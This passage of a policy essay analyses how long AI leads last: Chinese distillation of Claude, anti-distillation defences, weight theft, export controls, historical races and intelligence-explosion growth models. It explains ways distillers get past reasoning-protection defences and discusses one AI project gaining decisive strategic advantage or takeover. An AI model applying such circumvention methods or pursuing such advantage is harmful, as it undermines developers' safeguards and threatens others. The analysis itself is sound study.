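The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals should not be added. The totals average about 640,000 exchanges a day in the June disclosure and 1.6 million in the September one. Either Alibaba collected more as time went on, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

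Infobae also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude for its own AI research, including work on reinforcement learning and model design. A follower can get this kind of help from any strong model it can access, even if it never trains on the answers.

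Chinese officials and experts have rejected the accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, wrote that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, who described Anthropic's claims as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims baseless. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* summarises the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique used across the industry. The ministry also said, in a statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, that American companies have extensively distilled Chinese models.

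Anthropic also has critics outside China. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports the complaint that AI companies themselves train on copyrighted work, and the suspicion that Anthropic wants tighter rules for its competitors. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Most of these objections are about whether distillation is wrong and don't address whether it happened on the scale Anthropic describes.

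The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on 8 September that lists which American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Anthropic's numbers can't support a claim this strong, because they count what the companies collected and don't measure how much it improved their models.

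### How many months distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, has tried to estimate the benefit of distillation in months, using a method that ChinaTalk explains. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese counterparts, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments, it estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lag.

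A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so on average IFP counts each doubling of computing power as a little over three months of lead. The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage, which is uncertain. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put it at 10 to 100 times. At IFP's rate, that would be worth 11 to 22 months of lead. Since the measured lag is seven months, Chinese developers would be recovering 4 to 15 months.

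Distillation also may not account for all the months they recover. ChinaTalk notes that by waiting a few months, a follower can buy the same training data and practice environments as the leader for much less, and can learn which methods work before using scarce computing power on them. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that Chinese developers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months from following the Americans. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar estimate for distillation alone, telling the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without it.

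Directly measuring how much distillation helped a Chinese model would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that outside analysts have neither the models nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing the strengths of finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could be because science and programming skills are easier to distil or, equally plausibly, because Chinese developers put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

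CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contain between 150 and 400 billion *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. DeepSeek's R1 learned from worked examples totalling about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of the collected data would be orders of magnitude larger than that, but by the figures it cites, a third would be 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek collected 150,000 of the exchanges, about 1% of the total. That is at most 4 billion tokens, less than R1's worked examples. MiniMax collected over 80 times as much. The benefit probably varies widely among the three companies, so an average for China may not describe any of them well.

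### Attempts to stop distillation

American developers tightened access to their models after DeepSeek's early success, but this did not keep Chinese companies out. A US House committee concluded that Chinese users had kept their access through resellers and other intermediaries abroad, according to ASIS International. An intermediary can replace a banned account with another.

Developers also see only part of the traffic to their models. Many customers reach Claude or GPT through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and a distiller can split its requests among several of them. CNAS points out that cloud companies promise their customers privacy, which may prevent them from sharing signs of a distillation campaign with developers. The law offers limited help so far. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, noted that American export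 controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A bill to identify and punish it had passed a House committee in April.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced stronger defences, mainly to protect the reasoning Claude writes while working towards an answer. Distillers value this text most because it shows a model how to reach an answer. Anthropic now restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, screens requests for attempts to extract it, and charges repeat offenders even for blocked requests. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the company's claim that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data and that the system wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand. The defences might cost Anthropic about 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk reports a similar claim from OpenAI that its own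 testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%.

Cutting followers' data by 99% would reduce what they learn by less than that. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the earlier ones, they contained between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens. One percent of that is 14 to 38 billion tokens, at least twice the size of R1's set of worked examples. Not all of those tokens would be reasoning, and a frontier model today needs more data than R1 did, but a careful distiller could choose the most useful examples.

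ChinaTalk describes two other weaknesses. When Claude writes software, its edits and commands remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and a follower can run the finished code to check that it works. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on that reasoning performed well. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the new defences. Before those defences appeared, Uren (2026) had already published a column titled *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

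Even when defences don't stop distillation altogether, they can lengthen a lead by limiting followers to copying the leader's older models. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu first tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, but gave up because Fable's defences were too strong. Zhipu turned instead to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier.

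### Open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take the model back, because other people can keep running, adapting and training their copies. It also cannot monitor how people use those copies or cut off someone who misuses one. A developer or government that regrets an open release can only hold back later models.

Open weights do not include the data, training code and experience that went into making them. A company that downloads a model gets an excellent starting point but may not know how to build the next one. Many uses do not require that knowledge. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argues that Kimi K3 could upset the market without being the best model, because it performs near the frontier, costs 40% less and can run on a customer's own computers. Such a model lowers the prices that American companies can charge, which reduces the commercial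 value of being a few months ahead.

Chinese developers also benefit from one another's work. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports one explanation of how Chinese companies keep up, which is that DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others add the later stages of training. According to CNAS, once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, its competitors can distil the Chinese model in turn, and no American company can stop them.

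A defence against distillation therefore has to work against every capable developer that publishes its weights. If six such developers each had an independent 20% chance of getting past it, there would be a 74% chance that at least one succeeded, and the other five could then learn from its model. American companies could too, so the leader would get back some of what it had leaked, with improvements.

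### How Moonshot made Kimi K3

The American and Chinese accounts of Kimi K3 have very different implications for how long a lead can last. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* describes the dispute. Shortly after the model's release in July 2026, Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited original changes to its architecture.

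Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 after the Alibaba campaign that ended on 5 June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had less than six weeks to use Fable 5. MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that this was long enough to collect answers for the last stages of training, but it was probably too short to affect the long first stage.

Older versions of Claude may have mattered more than Fable. Anthropic's September report mentions only one case of distillation involving Fable or the company's Mythos-class models. According to Infobae, it was Zhipu that tried to copy Fable, while most of the requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. Kratsios's claim could still be true, because the report covers only selected cases and the government may have had other information.

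Moonshot could have distilled Claude, trained on restricted chips and also improved its architecture. How much each contributed matters for the next model. If Kimi K3 owed most to Claude, the United States could lengthen its lead by guarding its models better. If it owed most to smuggled or rented chips, stricter export controls would help. Neither measure would do much against a follower that found better methods by itself.

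### Stolen weights

Theft would give a follower the leader's model without waiting for anyone to publish it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use five security levels that RAND defined in 2024, each by the strongest attacker it can keep out. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 withstands routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 also withstands their top-priority operations.

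If AI companies are at level 2 or 3, as the two estimate, a determined state could probably steal a model. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 fits this estimate, because it was meant to stop criminals and corporate spies but did not cover states that single the company out. CNAS writes that American companies have since put a lot of money into protecting their weights. Distillation avoids this protection entirely, which may make it the more attractive route.

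The best-documented thefts mostly involve secrets other than model weights. In 2023, a hacker read discussions of OpenAI's technology on an internal forum but did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies. Weights have also leaked without espionage, as when Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public message board in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. Punto Informatico mentions that the White House suspects China has already had access to Mythos. This remains unproven, and China could have used the model without having its weights.

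This record is probably incomplete, because successful spies keep quiet and their victims may never notice. The measured lag suggests that Chinese companies do not regularly obtain the newest American weights, since their public models would otherwise be closer to the frontier. But an intelligence agency could steal a model and keep it for itself, which would not affect the measured lag.

A thief who steals the weights of the best model temporarily closes the gap. It can read all the model's reasoning and generate as many training examples as its chips allow, without facing Anthropic's new defences. But the leader's next model reopens the gap, and the thief must steal that too or build its own. The thief also needs skilled engineers to improve the model and chips to run it. If the leader uses its chips to run 160,000 copies of an AI researcher, a thief with a sixteenth of the chips can run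 10,000.

Securing a model's weights does not stop ideas from leaking in the ways that Arbel and Tokson describe. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Seven months is about the average lag of Chinese models, so a lead of that length might be normal even without theft or distillation. However, most frontier models need far more computing power than a small academic team can afford.

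### Chips and the length of the lead

Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies are short of computing power because of both export controls and a lack of capital. Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment can therefore limit what a follower does with the technology it copies.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did not expect China to make enough chips of its own to matter by 2027. Huawei can make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but it has relied on silicon wafers from the Taiwanese company TSMC. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC is far behind, and catching up would require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computing performance but also cost a third as much. A follower can therefore make up for weaker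 chips by using more of them, if it can produce enough.

In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier only through distillation and loopholes in export controls. It writes that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they deal with both. The lower end is close to IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead without distillation. But at IFP's rate, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times the follower's computing power, ten times the present advantage. This could happen if controls held while American companies kept building data centres, but stopping distillation alone would not be enough. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

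Critics of racing therefore cannot treat short leads as inevitable. If a government can double its lead through controls, being first becomes more valuable. In the earlier example, sprinting became worthwhile when the lead would last about 13 months, which is within Anthropic's range. Controls might thus strengthen the incentive to sprint. They might also strengthen China's incentive to strike, as Katzke and Futerman warned about locking down laboratories.

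### When the leader changes pace

The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. The skier may sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader that accelerates also speeds up its competitors. If the comparison is right, a leader that slows down also slows its competitors, and so loses less of its lead than it might fear.

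Suppose that the United States is seven months ahead and speeds up, making four extra months of progress. The lead would grow to 11 months if none of that extra progress reached Chinese developers, and to nine if half of it did. Suppose instead that the United States slowed down and gave up four months of progress. The lead would shrink to three months if Chinese developers lost no progress as a result, and to five if they lost half as much as the United States. The one-half share is an assumption, because IFP estimated how much distillation shortens the lag but not how followers respond when the leader changes speed.

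ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. One is to limit companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. Halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months, by IFP's conversion. The other way is to let companies develop models at full speed but release them later, after more safety testing. If they held each model for another six months, Chinese developers would have nothing new to distil during that time. The American lead in unreleased models might therefore stay the same or grow. American companies would lose some revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

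If the leader paused for long enough, Chinese developers would catch up and then have to advance on their own, with no one ahead to learn from. More of them may be able to do this if others give up distillation, as ByteDance has. The argument also assumes that what leaks is still useful by the time followers get it, which might not be true in a fast takeoff.

This argument applies more to countries than to companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are only weeks apart and have similar resources, so a company that slowed down alone would soon fall behind the other two. Regulation that slowed all three together would avoid this, and according to ChinaTalk, the United States could adopt it without an agreement with China.

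Successful defences against distillation could give the United States a stronger reason to sprint while leaving it as much room to slow down as before. Suppose that half of any change in the leader's pace reaches followers while they can distil its models, and none of it reaches them once they cannot. With distillation, IFP estimates the lead at 6.5 months, and each month of progress that the leader gave up would shorten the lead by half a month. Without distillation, the lead would eventually grow to 13 months, and each month of progress given up would shorten it by a full month. In both cases, the leader could give up 13 months of progress before its followers drew level. But each extra month of progress from a sprint would add a full month to the lead without distillation, compared with half a month with it.

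## How long technological leads lasted in earlier cases

Chinese AI developers trail American ones by about seven months. Earlier technology races are over, so historians know when the follower caught up and what the leader did in the meantime. The first three rows of the table cover twentieth-century races that Nick Bostrom compared in *Superintelligence* (2014). The fourth covers the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, dated by when the ships entered service.

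| Technology | First | Follower | Lead | How the follower caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | A large programme of its own, helped by spies |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 months | Mainly its own designs |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Rockets it had already developed |
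| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months | Its own shipyards, steelmakers and engineers |

The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted about one year or three, depending on which Soviet test counts. The American device of 1952 used a fission bomb to ignite a separate store of fusion fuel, a design that engineers could scale up almost without limit. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had layers of fusion fuel inside a fission bomb and was about 25 times less powerful. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb like the American one until 1955. But a bomber could carry the Soviet bomb of 1953, while the American device was the size of a small building and too large for any aircraft.

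The United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and it didn't need Soviet secrets to do so. The US Army had tested a rocket almost capable of reaching orbit a year before Sputnik, so the gap reflected American priorities more than ability.

None of the four leaders attacked the follower, and none kept the technology to itself for long. But these cases are not a fair sample. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggests that people remember the nuclear race because a country either has the bomb or does not. Technologies that improve gradually, as AI does, rarely have a clear finishing date.

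### The American nuclear monopoly

The Manhattan Project's scientists raced to build the first atomic bombs, fearing that Hitler would get the bomb first. In its peak year, the project took about 0.4% of American GDP. Germany was barely competing, having given up in 1942 on building a bomb in time for the war, but the Americans did not confirm this until late 1944.

The monopoly that followed was shorter than Washington expected. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017) attributes part of the Soviet success to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project who spied for Moscow. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union at least two years' notice that a plutonium bomb might work, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one. Historians usually estimate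 that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Even with the stolen design of the American plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union needed four years to build its own. It had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium, and the reactor did not start until June 1948. By contrast, a state that stole an AI model's weights could run the model almost at once if it already had enough chips.

The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949, a committee of American officers concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe. Poor intelligence also made an attack less likely. American officials thought the Soviet Union was still years away from a bomb,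 and in Bas and Coe's model, a leader does best to wait until its rival is close to success.

The four-year monopoly also gave the United States limited political power. Brow notes that the United States planned to use the bomb to offset the Soviet advantage in troops, and the bomb may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe. But during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

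The American lead in nuclear weapons was seven times as long as today's American lead in AI but brought no lasting dominance, which supports the critics of racing. The comparison is weaker if AI can do serious damage without a long military build-up, for example by hacking, since its owner could then act during a much shorter monopoly. It is also weaker if AI speeds up AI research, since the bomb did not help physicists design a better one.

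The United States was no less eager to be first after the Soviet atomic test ended its nuclear monopoly, and losing that lead gave it a reason to seek another. In January 1950, five months after the test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, although his government's main scientific advisers on nuclear weapons had recommended against a crash programme.

### HMS Dreadnought

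According to *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006), Britain wanted a lasting military advantage when it began building HMS *Dreadnought* in 1905. It worked in secret and finished the ship in little more than a year. The speed was also a signal to Germany that Britain could build more and bigger ships, and build them faster.

Earlier battleships carried a mix of large and medium guns. *Dreadnought* carried ten large ones, which gave it the firepower of two or three older ships, and its steam turbines made it faster. Germany's response began badly, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019). The German navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept working on outdated designs until late 1905. Its head, Admiral Tirpitz, resisted more capable ships because their cost might lose him political support, and he obstructed research on turbines.

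Germany still caught up quickly. Its first ship of the new type, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909 with old-fashioned piston engines, but German companies were making modern turbines by 1910 or 1911. Gilli and Gilli find that Germany matched the *Dreadnought* in three to five years and overtook Britain in some areas, including armour and gun-aiming equipment. They report that 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

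A seven-month lead in AI may be as large a gap in capability as a lead of about three years in battleships. At the rate of progress that Lyptus Research measured in hacking, a follower seven months behind can handle tasks less than half as long as the leader can. The difference in firepower between *Dreadnought* and earlier battleships was similar, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

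The naval race between Britain and Germany accelerated after *Dreadnought*'s launch, even though rivals quickly copied the ship. The race had already begun when Germany started expanding its fleet in 1898. In 1908, Germany decided to begin building four large warships a year. In 1909, amid a public scare about German shipbuilding, Britain approved eight in a single year. By August 1914, Britain had about 29 battleships and battlecruisers of the new type, and Germany had about 17.

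Part of the reason is that *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of them than anyone else. Britain began only a few ships ahead in the new type, so Germany could hope to come close. Harris and Vickers expect competitors to try hardest in this situation.

Britain may still have been right to move first. Robert Farley, a critic whom Gilli and Gilli answer in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), points out that Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain did. If another navy was about to build one, Britain's old fleet would soon have lost its value anyway, and moving first at least gave Britain a head start in the new contest.

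Admiral John Fisher, who was responsible for *Dreadnought*, suggested to King Edward VII that the British navy destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. The king rejected the idea, but Germans feared such an attack for years.

The *Dreadnought* case counts against the claim that short leads discourage competition, but Britain and Germany were mostly competing over the number of ships, not over who had a design first. A battleship could serve for decades, so every new one strengthened the fleet for any later war. Once both countries could build the same ship, the one with more shipyards and money had the advantage. Britain kept that advantage, and Germany cut its naval budgets as war with France and Russia became more likely. A similar contest in AI would be over chips and data centres, between states that all know how to train the best models. Diffusion would make being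 first less valuable, but it would not make the contest cheaper.

### Weapons that rivals could not copy

Gilli and Gilli argue that Germany could copy the *Dreadnought* because the technology of the time was simple, and that advanced weapons have since become much harder to imitate. They give Japan as an example. In 1905, most of its warships came from Britain, but by 1913 it had two battleships larger and faster than their British equivalents. By the 1990s, Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with American weapons makers for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

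They attribute the change to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them may interfere with the others. A stealth aircraft can become visible to radar if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch. Plans leave out much of what engineers learn from experience, and no engineer knows more than a fraction of the whole. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35.

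Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When the US Navy needed more of a material codenamed Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, few records existed and almost everyone who knew how to make it had left. Making it again took ten years and over $90 million.

A country that steals a design may also lack the tools to build it. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to produce them. The Soviet Union solved this problem in the 1980s by illegally buying machines from a Japanese company. Leads therefore depend partly on policy, as Farley argues in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He thinks export controls and intellectual property law have probably helped keep China behind, so complexity may not explain the whole American lead.

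China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Twenty years later, Gilli and Gilli judged the fighter inferior to the American F-22, even though China had spied extensively. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

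This assessment may be out of date. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* claims that China has caught up with the West or even passed it, and quotes Pakistani and Indian airmen on a clash between their air forces. The Chinese-made fighters Pakistan flew were not stealth aircraft, so the clash is weak evidence that China has matched the F-22.

Brow thinks the American advantage in stealth lasted nearly twenty years, from the mid-1980s to 2002. He considers it over by then because China and Russia were building defences to keep American forces at a distance, not because they had copied the aircraft. The end date is rough, since he takes it from the year a Washington think tank published its first papers on these defences. But a follower can reduce the value of a lead without matching the technology. A state that trailed in AI hacking, for example, could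 disconnect its most important systems from outside networks.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* asserts that commanding technological leads have always eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. Even if this is true, a twenty-year lead, like the one in stealth, is long enough to win several wars. Anyone who argues that followers in AI will soon catch up therefore needs some reason to think AI is easier to copy than stealth was.

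### Copying software

Gilli and Gilli regard software as complex. The F-35 runs on 5.6 million lines of code, and they blame software for most of the delays in advanced weapons. But finished software is much easier to copy than to write. Someone who steals the plans of a fighter still has to build it, whereas a model's weights are the finished product, and a thief can copy them perfectly and run as many copies as the available chips allow.

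AI secrets are also easier to reach than nuclear secrets were. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models sit in networked data centres owned by private companies, whereas governments kept their nuclear secrets in classified facilities. Companies also sometimes publish important methods. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

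A rival that steals a model's weights also faces the Fogbank problem when it tries to build the next model. The weights do not contain the experience of the people who trained the model, so the rival must hire those people or learn the same lessons itself.

Weapons designed with the help of AI will still have to be built. Shipbuilding workers need six to eight years to approach their best productivity, according to Gilli and Gilli, and a brilliant submarine design would not shorten their training. They also wrote in 2019 that AI could complement engineers' intuition but not replace it. If AI has since become better at such work, it could help a leader turn its lead into weapons sooner, but it could also help followers work out what stolen plans leave out.

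### Armies that have to reorganise

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training or operations. Some states can afford a technology but cannot make those changes.

A German physicist discovered the principle behind radar in the 1880s, a German inventor demonstrated a working device in 1904, and Germany had the stronger science and industry. Yet Brow finds that Britain had the advantage by 1940, because it had joined its radar stations and fighter squadrons in a single system of command. Germany used radar only sporadically, and before the Battle of Britain its air force's intelligence chief did not mention the British network as a threat.

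Horowitz's work supports the premise that turning a technology into power takes time, but this delay does not by itself eliminate a lead. Suppose one state develops a military AI in January 2027, its rival does so in August, and each needs three years to build forces around it. The leader has those forces in January 2030 and the rival has them in August 2030, so the lead is still seven months.

The leader's advantage disappears if the rival can convert its AI into military forces seven months faster, perhaps by copying an organisation the leader has already tested. The advantage grows if the rival's generals resist change. If they delayed the rival so that it needed five years instead of three, the leader would have the new forces to itself for 31 months. A short lead in technology could therefore become a much longer lead in military power, even if the rival copied every model within months.

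Slow conversion gives the rival time to respond. It may see the leader training new units and building new factories, and it can use those three years to copy the forces, prepare defences, negotiate or plan an attack.

### Spread through the economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises above its rivals economically by spreading general-purpose technologies through its economy faster than they do, even if someone else invented them. These technologies, such as electricity, have so many uses that they can transform a whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, for instance, but the United States became the most productive large economy. Ding attributes this to the wide use of machine tools in American industry and to the many engineers trained to work with them.

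This kind of spread takes decades, because companies have to redesign their work and people have to learn new skills. If AI follows the same pattern, a seven-month lead in the best model will matter much less than differences in how widely countries use AI. In that case, Ding's work supports the case against sprinting and gives governments a reason to spend more on education and adoption.

A lead in using a technology can outlast the secrets behind it. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Other countries copied its machines anyway, but Britain remained the leading industrial economy for decades. A government that accepted Ding's argument might race to deploy AI instead of racing to train the next model, and rush unsafe systems into hospitals, banks and the army.

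In a podcast by the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book does not fully explain Britain's rise. In the book, he asks how new technology could have made Britain the most productive economy, if technology drove that rise. His evidence is about productivity over decades, so it has little bearing on a sudden military use such as hacking. Earlier general-purpose technologies also spread slowly because people had to learn how to use them and reorganise around them. AI that could do much of this itself might spread through an economy considerably faster than electricity did.

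## Growth models in which a short lead becomes lasting

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI that could do AI research would help its owner build the next version. This is the main reason to think that a lead of months could last when much longer leads in the past did not. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a still better machine. He called what would follow an *intelligence explosion*. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the idea depends on repetition, with one AI building a second, the second a third, and so on.

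New chips and factories would take time to build, so recent work focuses on software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) examines a case in which AI improves only the algorithms, data and code behind AI, while still running on existing chips. According to the paper, the evidence that this could cause an intelligence explosion is preliminary.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a belief much like Aschenbrenner's and Tan's, that once AI does all the research, progress depends on how good the best AI is at it, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the two are similar in size, overall research effort should grow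 at roughly AI's rate, fast enough for a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

### What six months are worth

Suppose a leader and a follower improve along the same path, with the follower six months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is 2.8 times as capable on any given date. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, although its lead is still six months.

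| Capability doubles every | Gap with a six-month lead | Gap with a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |
| Half a month | 4,096 times | 4 times |

The lead in the six-month column is similar to the American lead over China, and the lead in the one-month column is similar to those among American companies. A takeoff therefore has to be much faster to open a wide gap between companies than between countries.

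If better AI speeds up research, each doubling of capability may take less time than the last. Suppose the first takes four months, the second two, the third one, and so on. These periods add up to eight months, at which point capability in this growth model becomes infinite. A follower that started six months later is then only halfway through its first doubling.

Real growth would reach some limit set by chips, electricity or physics. Suppose progress stops after ten doublings, when the leader's AI is about 1,000 times as capable as at the start. The leader gets there just before the end of the eighth month, and the follower draws level six months later. Self-improvement alone therefore gives the leader an enormous but temporary advantage. To make the lead last, the leader has to use those six months to do something the follower cannot undo, such as building a much larger industry or wrecking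 the follower's project.

A lead in AI capability also does not produce a proportional lead in power. An AI that is 64 times as capable might handle tasks 64 times as long, or do 64 times as much research per chip, but neither would make an army 64 times as strong.

### Kokotajlo's argument and the flaw he found in it

A short lead might be decisive even if many projects advance together and none suddenly leaps ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) started from his opponents' assumption that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution "but 10x-100x faster", a phrase he took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

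Kokotajlo claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should bring the same superiority as a 30-year lead did then.

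To gain such a lead, a project would keep its discoveries secret. Every project can use public discoveries, but the leader can also use the largest stock of private ones, so it can pull away from each rival without out-researching the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world. He imagined a one-year lead that spying, sales and leaks reduce to six months, and equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace. But his multiplier gives 5 to 50 years, which might fall well short of the 30 years he needed.

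In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew a key step for a different reason. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival finds 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas put it less than four months behind. A lead in time therefore shrinks as research speeds up, unless the lead in ideas grows just as fast.

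Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If each project uses only its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a great deal.

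He concluded that the more widely research is spread, the less likely any one project is to gain a decisive advantage. He still thought a single company could gain one if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

The correction matters less if power depends on the capability gap between the leader and its rivals than if it depends on how far behind they are in time. Kokotajlo granted that power might depend on the capability gap. If it does, his original conclusion still holds wherever the leader makes most of its progress in private. If the leader relies on public research, as most AI companies have until now, its rivals progress along with it.

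### Research at machine speed, leaks at human speed

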